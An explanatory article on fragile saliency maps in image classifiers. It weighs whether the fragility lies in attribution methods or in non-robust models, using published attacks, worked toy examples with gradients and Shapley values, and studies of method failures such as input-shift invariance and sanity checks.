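# Fragile Saliency Maps: Flawed Attribution Methods or Non-Robust Models?

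## What is a fragile saliency map, and what are the two explanations of it?

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that some procedure scores as having mattered for a model's prediction. Most work on saliency maps concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that give an image one label from a fixed list, such as "trailer truck" or "malignant". The classifier doesn't give reasons for its label. To help explain the label, an attribution method scores every pixel for its part in the prediction, and the map shows these scores as brightness over the image. Engineers use these maps to look for mistakes in a model. In medicine or lending, people may treat a map as the reason for a decision.

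*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; published at AAAI 2019) begins with an imagined case. A classifier labels a pathology image malignant, and the map highlights one section of the tissue, which a doctor might then choose for a biopsy. A second image that looks identical to the first also gets the label malignant, but its map highlights a very different section. Both labels are correct, but the doctor still doesn't know which section to biopsy. The paper also gives a real case, in which an attack changed each pixel value in a photograph of a trailer truck by at most 8 (about 3% of the range, if pixels run from 0 to 255). The label stayed "trailer truck", but the bright area of the map moved to a cloud above the truck.

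A saliency map is fragile if a change to the input too small to see can substantially change the map without changing the predicted label.

### From a class score to a map

A classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and predicts the class with the largest. (A further step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities.) Write $f(x)$ for the logit of the predicted class on input $x$. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of that score with respect to each input feature:

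$$\phi_{\text{grad}}(x)_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient's $i$-th entry is the rate at which the score rises or falls as pixel $i$ changes slightly. Maps usually show its absolute value. If the model were linear, $f(x)=w^\top x$, the gradient would be $w$ for every image and the map could not be fragile, so a fragile map requires curvature or kinks in the model.

The input gradient misses features whose effect has levelled off. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function of one feature, $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although setting the feature to 0 would reduce the function's value from 1 to 0.

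Integrated gradients is a repair for this. It takes a baseline input $u$, often a black image, averages the gradients along the straight line from $u$ to $x$, and multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$\phi_{\text{IG}}(x)_i=(x_i-u_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(u+\alpha(x-u)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0 and $x=2$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying that by 2 gives 1, which equals the increase in the score. However, the result depends on the baseline, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

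### The attack

Finding a fragile map is an optimisation problem. With $\phi$ for the attribution method, $\hat y(x)$ for the predicted label and $\delta$ for the perturbation, Ghorbani and colleagues look for

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad \hat y(x+\delta)=\hat y(x)$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two maps are, and $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$ means that no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. An ordinary adversarial example has the same bound but is designed to change the predicted label.

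They used several versions of $D$. One lowers the scores of the $k$ pixels that initially ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses (this produced the cloud). The search takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases $D$, and trims the perturbation whenever it exceeds the bound. Among the steps that left the label unchanged, it keeps the map that differs most from the original. Each map's scores sum to one, so an attack can't succeed by making the whole map brighter or dimmer.

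*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Dombrowski and colleagues, explains that a ReLU network's prediction is piecewise linear, so its gradient attribution is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the borders. Within a piece, the attribution's own gradient is therefore zero, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues got around this by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, only while searching for the perturbed images. Those images still worked against the original network.

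### What the 2019 experiment found

The main experiment used 512 random images from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, all correctly classified by SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network from 2016. For each image they computed maps with the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through the layers by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image. They compared the maps before and after perturbation by the rank correlation of all the scores and by the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that stayed in the top 1,000.

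The attacks changed the saliency maps far more than random noise did, without significantly reducing confidence in the prediction. But random noise also changed the maps a lot. For all three methods, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels on average stayed in the top 1,000 when every pixel was moved up or down by 8 at random.

With a 30% overlap, the noisy maps were still clearly related to the originals. An image of the size these networks use has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 20 of their top 1,000. According to an appendix to the paper, random noise changed local pockets of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape. The overlap figure probably makes the change look larger than it would to a person comparing the two maps. This isn't true of the centre-of-mass attack, which caused the largest visible change.

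Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images. The CIFAR-10 maps were generally less fragile, as one would expect if fragility grows with the number of input dimensions.

### Newer measurements

This result is old and comes from an old network, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 do not repeat it exactly. The closest is in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026). They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another through attention. Both were trained from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. For each image, they searched for the worst perturbation and measured the distance between the maps before and after it, each scaled to length one,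 with a penalty if the model's output changed. On this scale, 0 means no change and the maximum is about 2. The ResNet averaged 0.61 and the transformer 0.11. Leaving the penalty aside, 0.61 corresponds to two maps about 35 degrees apart. The spread around that average was 0.5, so the maps must have changed much more for some images than for others. They also took gradients of log-probabilities instead of logits, and gave the transformer ReLU units, which it does not normally have.

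Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found the ResNet more stable than the transformer, the reverse of the previous result. They ran 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, perturbing each image slightly three times and scoring how much the map changed. The input gradient scored 0.77 on ResNet-50 and 2.69 on ViT-B/16, where lower is more stable. The two studies differ in training data, in the kind of perturbation and in whether a change in the map's overall size counts, so neither is a safe basis for ranking architectures. Integrated gradients was slightly less stable than the input gradient on ResNet-50 (0.89) but much more stable on ViT-B/16 (1.11). Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences between their scores may be due to chance.

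The sensitivity to plain noise does carry over from 2019. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of classifiers that separate generated from real pictures, mild random noise on 184 images reordered pixel importance "almost arbitrarily". As a control, the same experiment included a map that was identical for every input. It scored zero for sensitivity, which shows that a map can be completely stable and contain no information about the model.

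### Two explanations

Each of these experiments combines a model with an attribution method, and either could be responsible for the change.

The first explanation attributes the change in the map to the model. A function's derivative can change sharply between two nearby points even when its value barely changes. If this is what happens, each map is accurate for its own input, and the difference between them reflects a property of the network. Ghorbani and colleagues held this view, although their title suggests otherwise. Nielsen and colleagues, surveying later work, say that recent research attributes manipulated maps to weaknesses of the network, such as decision boundaries that are not smooth. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also focus on the model. They keep the attribution methods fixed and study how training affects the maps.

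The second explanation is that the attribution method is flawed. If the label, the confidence and the evidence behind them stay the same, the saliency map should too, and a method that returns a different map is responding to something irrelevant. Nielsen and colleagues require this consistency of every explanation method, and they cite methods that respond to a constant shift of the input that the network ignores. Their tutorial therefore contains material supporting both explanations.

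Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, also describe attribution methods as highly non-robust. They added noise to each of 100 images many times and tested whether each pixel reliably stayed in, or out of, the top-scoring group. For pixels that did, a theorem guarantees that their place in a smoothed version of the map will survive any sufficiently small change to the image. For input gradients and integrated gradients computed at the input layer, almost no pixels had this guarantee. A missing guarantee is weaker evidence of fragility than a measured change, and the noise was far stronger than the perturbations the guarantee covers. Still, a method called RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the score each time, did much better than either, and because it was tested on the same networks, the difference has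 to come from the method.

This supports the second explanation, but not decisively, because RISE and the input gradient measure different quantities. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper on medical images, rejects the choice between the two explanations. Even with architecture and training held constant, its rankings of diseases by map stability depended heavily on the attribution method. It concludes that stability belongs to the model and method together, and that testing one method is not enough to call a model's explanations stable.

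Much of the disagreement turns on what a map is for. Local sensitivity is how fast the score changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount, which is what the input gradient measures. Reliance is how much the prediction would change if the feature were gone:

$$\text{reliance}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ replaced})$$

The replacement might be black, an average value or random noise, and the choice can change the answer. In a linear model, one quantity is just the other multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its replacement. In a neural network, one can be large while the other is near zero.

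The one-feature function from earlier gives an example of a fragile map with a single pixel. When $x$ moves from 0.999 to 1.001, the score rises only from 0.999 to 1, and reliance, with 0 as the replacement, changes just as little. The input gradient, however, drops from 1 to 0. Both gradients correctly describe local sensitivity, but anyone who took the gradient for reliance would wrongly conclude that the feature had suddenly stopped mattering. Integrated gradients barely changes here because it averages over the whole path, though the attacks of 2019 show that it is not immune in general.

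The two explanations also lead to different expectations about what happens when someone changes the model and leaves the attribution method alone. The usual way of doing so is adversarial training. Standard training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of error, on the training images as they are. Adversarial training first perturbs each image, within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$, so as to raise the loss as much as possible, and then trains on the result:

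$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, and in practice a few gradient steps approximate it. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacker's images, with $y$ as the correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ as the training data. Bhusal and colleagues compared this with standard training on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.9% to 80.5%.

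If fragile maps come from an unstable model, this training should make them steadier, and if they come from the attribution method, it should help much less. The test doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations, because the formula only requires the loss to stay low near each training image, so that the predicted label stays the same (prediction robustness). It has no term for the input gradient, and a score can stay within narrow limits while its slope changes a great deal.

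## Can two opposite maps of the same prediction both be correct?

Two opposite maps can both be correct if each describes only its own input. Ghorbani and colleagues used this argument to defend the methods they had attacked. They say that the input gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, so the method is "doing what it is supposed to do", and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. They add that the fact that maps can be manipulated doesn't make them meaningless, just as adversarial examples don't make neural networks useless.

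This claim is hard to dispute for input gradients, since the gradient at an image is by definition the sensitivity at that image. For the same reason, it doesn't settle much. It doesn't cover integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, whose maps also changed in the experiment and which don't measure the response to tiny changes. It also leaves open whether the doctor choosing a biopsy site wanted to know the sensitivity at one exact image.

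### How the gradient can turn while the score stands still

For a small perturbation $\delta$, calculus gives one approximation for the change in the score and another for the change in the gradient:

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)^\top\delta,\qquad \nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H(x)\,\delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives $H_{ij}=\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. An attack on the map needs a $\delta$ that makes $H\delta$ large and keeps $\nabla f^\top\delta$ close to zero. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so its gradient map can't be fragile. Its score can still change a lot, so a model may have perfectly stable maps and labels that are easy to flip.

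Ghorbani and colleagues then work through the simplest curved model, a weighted sum of the pixels passed through a curved function $g$, so that $f(x)=g(w^\top x)$. Relative to its original size, the gradient for pixel $i$ changes by

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i}=\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\;w^\top\delta$$

If the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length one with equal entries, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 inputs) and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The same change per pixel therefore affects the gradient much more in a larger image, which fits the finding that ImageNet maps were more fragile than CIFAR-10 maps.

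The right-hand side of this derivation is the same for every pixel, so the gradient grows or shrinks as a whole and always points along $w$. The scaling that Ghorbani and colleagues apply to every map removes this change, so by their own measure, the model they present as the simplest one open to attack is immune. The relative brightness of two pixels can change only if a network has at least two units with different weights, whose shares in the gradient vary from input to input.

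They also point out that in this model, the direction that changes the gradient most is the direction that changes the score most, so nobody can attack the map without disturbing the prediction. This is no longer true in a two-layer network. They measured the angle between the two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the map's fragility can be orthogonal to the prediction's.

In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant inside each linear piece and jumps at the borders between pieces. The Hessian is zero inside each piece, so the formula does not capture these jumps.

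### A model with two features and one kink

A model small enough to check by hand has just one such border:

$$S(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)+5$$

A small ReLU network can compute this exactly, because $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. If both features lie between 0 and 1, the score never falls below 5, so no perturbation can change the label when the only other class has a constant logit of 4.

Point A is $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and point B is $(0.99,\,1.00)$. Each feature differs by 0.01 between them, and the score is 6.00 at both. The input gradient is $(1,0)$ at A and $(0,1)$ at B, so the map shifts entirely from the first feature to the second.

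Integrated gradients with a zero baseline still gives opposite maps. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to A, $x_1$ stays larger than $x_2$, so the gradient is $(1,0)$ at every step and the attribution is $(1.00,\,0)$. On the line to B, the attribution is $(0,\,1.00)$. Averaging helped in the previous section's one-feature example because the path crossed the kink, whereas these paths run alongside the kink without crossing it.

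Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory, add the features to a baseline one at a time and record how much the score rises as each one arrives. The rise depends on the order of arrival, so a feature's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. With $v$ for the score when only the listed features are present, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, write the case of two features as

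$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big(v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big)+\tfrac12\big(v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big)$$

With absent features set to zero, the attribution to $x_1$ at point A is $\phi_1=\tfrac12(6.00-5.00)+\tfrac12(6.00-5.99)=0.505$, and the attribution to $x_2$ is 0.495. At B the two values swap, so each feature's attribution changes by only 0.01.

| | Point A: (1.00, 0.99) | Point B: (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
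| Score | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |
| Fall in score when one feature becomes zero | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |

The gradient map at A is accurate for what it measures. Raising $x_1$ by 0.005 raises the score by 0.005, and raising $x_2$ by 0.005 does nothing. But the map is seriously misleading if read as showing that the model relies on $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by only 0.01, because $x_2$ then determines the score. The gradient holds only while $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, and at A the difference between them is no more than the size of the perturbation.

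In the last row of the table, removing one feature at a time makes both features look almost worthless, although removing both lowers the score by a full point. The numbers in that row barely change between A and B. But scaling them to sum to one turns $(0.01,\,0)$ into $(1,0)$ and $(0,\,0.01)$ into $(0,1)$, so a tiny change in reliance can flip the map completely.

So each map is right or wrong only relative to a question. If the question is which feature moves the score when someone nudges it, the answer really does change between A and B, and a map that stayed the same would be wrong. If the question is how to share out the rise from 5 to 6, a nearly equal split is reasonable at both points, and the gradient is a poor answer at either. Even for the same question there can be several defensible answers. The integrated gradients and the Shapley values at A both sum to 1.00, the full rise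 in the score. They divide it differently because integrated gradients raises the two features together and Shapley values raise them one after the other, in both orders. (Averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood much wider than 0.01 would also give roughly half to each feature.)

The example also gives a reason to question Ghorbani and colleagues' use of "fragile" to describe the network. This model's score never changes by more than the largest change in a feature, and its label can't change at all. Only its gradient is unstable, so calling the model fragile just repeats that its gradient map changes. The claim has more content if something else in the network changes along with the gradient, such as the features it detects or the steps by which it reaches the label. Arithmetic on a toy model can't show whether that happens.

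### Two inputs that take different branches

A decision tree can process two nearly identical inputs differently. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, describe a tree that first tests whether the second feature is above or below 3. Two inputs differ only in that feature, which is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other. The tree sends them down different branches, where it probably tests quite different features, so correct explanations for the two inputs should differ. Zhou and colleagues conclude that robustness "generally conflicts with correctness".

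This is a stronger case than the maximum, because anyone can follow the tree and see two different sequences of tests. But here too, whether the explanations differ depends on the question. A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so the input gradient is zero for every feature at both inputs (unless some other feature sits exactly on a threshold). Two identical blank maps are therefore correct accounts of local sensitivity. The explanations differ only if the question is which features the tree tested. An accurate list of those tests answers that question but is unstable, and an input gradient doesn't contain the information.

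### Must a faithful explanation jump?

A theorem from Sengupta and colleagues looks at first like a proof that faithful maps have to be fragile. They call an explanation $E$ locally faithful at $x$ if there is a constant $c>0$ such that, for every $x'$ close to $x$,

$$d\big(E(x),E(x')\big)\;\ge\;c\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|$$

where $d$ is the distance between two explanations. In words, whenever the output changes, the explanation must change at least in proportion. Now suppose that the model's output jumps at $x$, so that perturbations as small as one likes still change it by at least some fixed amount $\eta$. The explanation must then change by at least $c\eta$ under those same perturbations. It can't settle down as the perturbations shrink, so it isn't stable at $x$.

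The proof is sound, but it depends on a jump in the output. The output is the same at points A and B, so the condition only requires the distance between the two maps to be zero or more, which is true of any two maps, including identical ones. The maximum function has no jumps elsewhere, and the logits of an ordinary ReLU network are continuous as well. A classifier's label does jump at the decision boundary, but an attack on a saliency map keeps the label fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the maps in the 2019 experiment had to change. Sengupta and colleagues don't claim that it does. They explain that the result concerns models whose output can jump under arbitrarily small changes to the input, and they suggest smoothing such a model or measuring stability away from its jumps.

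The theorem applies to the decision tree if the leaves on the two sides of the threshold give different outputs. If they give the same output, the theorem doesn't require the explanation to differ, even though the tree has run different tests.

Sengupta and colleagues' definition of local faithfulness rejects the input gradient as an explanation of a linear model, even though the gradient fully describes how the model's score responds to every feature. The gradient is the same everywhere while the output varies, so $d$ is zero when the right-hand side isn't. They wanted a condition that would exclude constant explanations, which are stable but uninformative, but this one also excludes a constant explanation that is correct.

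Shapley values pass the test. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains why for SHAP, the most common software for computing them. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the model's average prediction. If every SHAP value stays within some tolerance across a region, the prediction can't vary by more than the sum of those tolerances. SHAP values can therefore be stable only if the model is.

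The converse is false, because contributions can swap between features without changing their sum. In the example above, the integrated gradients attributions total 1.00 at both A and B but credit opposite features. SHAP values can do something similar in practice. Günther and colleagues plotted the SHAP value of age for one patient in a heart-disease dataset and for the 50 most similar patients, and the values included both positive and negative ones even among patients of nearly the same age. These patients also differ in other features, so the plot doesn't test invisible perturbations, but it does show that Shapley values can't be relied on to be as stable as they are between A and B.

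Sengupta and colleagues also prove that explanations change only a little if the model is smooth and the explanation depends smoothly on the model's output. This result applies to explanations computed from the output alone, so it doesn't cover the input gradient. A and B have the same output, 6.00, but opposite gradients.

One could repair the theorem for fragile maps by replacing outputs with gradients in the definition, but this would assume the point in dispute, that an explanation should track local sensitivity. Under the new definition, an explanation would have to change at least in proportion to the gradient, so any faithful map would have to change between A and B.

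### Should explanations be stable anyway?

Many people want stable explanations because they want something a person can use, not because they misunderstand the calculus. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of how researchers define the properties of explanations, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note that users often assume an explanation of one input will hold for inputs that look similar to them. If that assumption is wrong, they may misapply the explanation. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who learns that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and naturally expects similar values for similar patients.

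In 2018 David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola gave the demand for stability a formula. For an explanation $\phi$, it takes the worst ratio, within a radius $r$, between the change in the explanation and the change in the input:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\;\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

Between points A and B, the ratio is 100 for the input gradient and 1 for Shapley values. If the points are ten times closer, the gradient's ratio rises to 1,000, while the Shapley ratio stays at 1.

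The model appears in this formula only through its explanation. If the model's behaviour changes abruptly and the explanation changes with it, the score is bad, because no term accounts for the change in the model. Anyone who aims for a low ratio is therefore asking for stable explanations even of unstable models. However, according to Subhash and colleagues, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warned that enforcing the bound over the whole input space might reduce fidelity. Zhou and colleagues mention that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also designed a model trained to have stable explanations of its own. This approach changes the model, so its explanations can be stable without misdescribing it.

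The objection to the general demand for stability is that it requires inaccurate explanations. Zhou and colleagues make this point with the tree. Subhash and colleagues make it about the formula, arguing that an explanation with a low enough ratio is insensitive to every small change in the input, including those that change the model's prediction. They recommend making explanations as stable as possible while keeping them faithful, and accept that a faithful explanation of a quickly changing function may also have to change quickly.

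A later family of measures, meant to be fairer, divides the change in the explanation by the change in something inside the model. Subhash and colleagues describe a version from Agarwal and colleagues (2022) that uses the model's internal representations, or its logits if nothing else is available. The version with logits, relative output stability, penalizes a change in the explanation less when the output changes too. The logits don't change between A and B, so the denominator is just the small floor that prevents division by zero, and the gradient gets about as bad a score as the measure allows. Using this measure therefore means assuming that a change in slope with no change in output doesn't count as a change in the model.

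The charge of misreporting applies to someone who wants input gradients to stay the same when the slope changes, but not to someone who reports the Shapley values at A and B, which are both stable and accurate. Whether stability conflicts with correctness depends on the question the map is meant to answer, and much of the dispute is between people who have chosen different questions.

Stable attributions can also mislead. Günther and colleagues show a patient whose neighbours have stable SHAP values for age that rise with age, so a doctor would conclude that the patient's risk would be higher if they were older. When they varied only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The other features' SHAP values can also change with age, and a plot for age alone leaves that out. The plotted values were stable and correct as SHAP values, but they would still have misled the doctor about how the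 patient's predicted risk changes with age.

Zhou and colleagues treat stability as part of how easily people can understand an explanation, separate from whether the explanation is correct. They have some evidence that people are likely to generalise from explanations too quickly. In a sentence that a sentiment classifier rated as positive, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48. A reader might naturally infer that words even more positive than "memorable" have values at least as high, but this rule held only 3.1% of the time in their data. To be right 90% of the time, the rule had to allow any value from −0.01 to 1, which made it nearly useless. Even with no attacker involved, the model treats similar words differently in different sentences, so a correct explanation of one sentence is a poor guide to the next.

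Günther and colleagues propose a way around the dispute, in which the provider reports where an explanation holds on what they call an explanation card. For the heart-disease model, the card shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, along with the largest and smallest change in the prediction among those patients when age varies. If the band between the two is wide, the doctor knows not to read the plot as the effect of age. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP values accompanied by a region of stability carry information about the model, as long as the region has positive probability and the tolerances are small enough.

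At point A, such a card could specify that the gradient is $(1,0)$ as long as $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, a margin of 0.01 here. Photographs would be much harder, because Günther and colleagues designed their cards for tables with a modest number of features, and an image has tens of thousands of pixels. In the 2019 experiment, random noise alone replaced most of the top-ranked pixels in the map. For many input-gradient maps of that kind, an accurate card would therefore have to give a region of stability smaller than noise that most people wouldn't notice.

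## Which failures come from the attribution method alone?

An attribution method alone is at fault if its map changes while the model's function stays fixed, or if its map stays the same after the function is destroyed. The 2019 attack changes the input, and the network's gradient really is different at the new input, so it shows neither kind of failure. Researchers have found clear failures of both kinds, but most have little to do with why a tiny change to an image can greatly change its map.

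### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax turns the logits $f_1,\dots,f_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same number $t$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^t$, which cancels, even if $t$ depends on the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding a function $g(x)$ to every logit therefore changes every logit gradient by $\nabla g(x)$ without changing any probability. Since $g$ can be any function, the logit gradient can be almost anything.

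Suppose a classifier with two classes and three features has logits $f_1=2x_1$ and $f_2=2x_2$. At $x=(1,\,0,\,0.5)$ the logits are $(2,0)$, the first class has probability 0.88, and the gradient of its logit is $(2,0,0)$. Adding $10x_3$ to both logits changes them to $(7,5)$ and the gradient to $(2,0,10)$, but the probability is still 0.88. The saliency map now gives the third feature five times the score of the first, although $x_3$ has no effect on any probability.

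The new gradient is a correct derivative of the logit. The mistake is to treat the logit as if it were the prediction.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built this shift into VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer and added 10 times that sum to every logit. They then ran Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their average gradients and sums them into a coarse heatmap. The heatmap moved to the upper left corner when they computed it from the logits, whether the picture showed a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, but it didn't move when they computed it from the probabilities. They tested only a few pictures, so this shows only that the failure is possible. Lerma and Lucas also show that further training wouldn't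 remove the extra connection, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and its derivative with respect to $t$ is therefore zero. For the same reason, they think such a shift could arise by accident.

They contrast this with a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark in the photographs. A heatmap over the watermark correctly shows a fault in the model, even though it looks wrong. The heatmap in the corner gives no information about how the altered VGG19 classifies.

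The usual remedy is to explain a quantity in which $g$ cancels, such as the probability or the difference between two logits. The gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla p_c=p_c\Big(\nabla f_c-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j\Big)$$

In the example, this map is $(0.21,\,-0.21,\,0)$ both before and after the shift. The gradient of $f_1-f_2$ is $(2,-2,0)$, the same map on a larger scale. Both maps give $x_2$ a nonzero score, while the original logit map left it at zero even though raising $x_2$ lowers the probability of the first class.

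Each version of the remedy has a drawback. The probability gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With logits of $(10,0)$, the factor that multiplies the logit difference's gradient falls from 0.105 to about 0.00005. Srinivas and Fleuret warn of the same problem with loss gradients, which are so close to zero on very confident predictions that noise can easily dominate them. The gradient of a logit difference doesn't shrink in this way, but someone has to choose the comparison class, and "soccer ball rather than maze" may give a different map from "soccer ball rather than dog".

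Removing the shift also doesn't guarantee a stable slope. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency wave, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. The same problem arose in the $\max(x_1,x_2)$ example, where the slope changed but the score did not. Here, though, the model's function has also changed slightly, so the attribution method may not be the only cause of the failure.

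The softmax shift compares two models at one input, whereas the 2019 attack compares two inputs to one model. Adding $10x_3$ would make the map steadier, because it adds the same large constant to the gradient everywhere. But choosing $g(x)=0.01\sin(1000x_3)$ makes the map fragile. Moving $x_3$ from 0 to 0.00157 then changes the logit gradient from $(2,0,10)$ to $(2,0,0)$, although the probabilities don't depend on $x_3$. This fragility comes entirely from the choice to explain a logit. That choice can't explain fragile maps in general, because the fragile ResNet maps that Mehrpanah and colleagues measured came from log-probabilities, which no softmax shift can affect.

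### Shifting every input by a constant

Pixel values can run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0, and a network can work equally well with either. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this to build two networks that differ only in their encoding. A neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x+b$. If every input becomes $x+m$, changing the bias to $b-w^\top m$ leaves the neuron's value as it was:

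$$w^\top(x+m)+b-w^\top m=w^\top x+b$$

All later layers therefore receive the same values, and the two networks give the same output for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the maps should also be the same, and they call this requirement input invariance. They tested it on a small network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy.

A two-pixel example shows what goes wrong. A model's score is $2x_1+x_2$, and its input image has one white pixel and one black pixel. In the first encoding, the image is $(1,0)$. The second encoding subtracts 1 from each pixel, so the image becomes $(0,-1)$ and the formula for the score becomes $2x_1+x_2+3$.

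| | First encoding | Second encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| Input gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in their networks. The input gradient didn't change, but three other methods did: gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the layers in proportion to each input's contribution. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, changed whenever the method it averaged changed.

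A baseline of zeros is a black image in the first encoding and a white image in the second, so the first map shows how the score differs from that of a black image, and the second how it differs from that of a white one. If the baseline shifts with the data, from $u$ to $u+m$, integrated gradients gives the same map for any constant $m$, because the difference $x-u$ and the gradients along the path stay the same. The failure therefore comes from the rule for choosing the baseline, not from averaging the gradients.

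A black baseline is a better rule, but it also fails if the constant differs from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard image to every input and adjusted the biases to compensate. The checkerboard was now the equivalent of a black image, so a uniformly dark baseline no longer matched it. They also solved for a constant that would make one digit's map look like a drawing of a cat, and the cat was visible in the map of every method in that experiment except PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the covariance of the data. Adding the same constant to every input doesn't change that covariance.

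Sensitivity to a constant input shift is a failure of the methods, but it differs from fragility. The shift can be large and comes with a change to the network's biases, whereas the 2019 attacks changed only the image. The input gradient is unaffected by any constant shift, while integrated gradients can be affected, even though integrated gradients was harder to attack in 2019. Normalising the data can protect many methods against a known shift, but it does not reduce the network's curvature.

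### Destroying the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the opposite experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, another ImageNet network, with random numbers one block at a time, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps after each of the 17 steps. A map that depended on what the network had learned should have changed.

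The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, gave nearly the same map throughout. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Guided Backprop's maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

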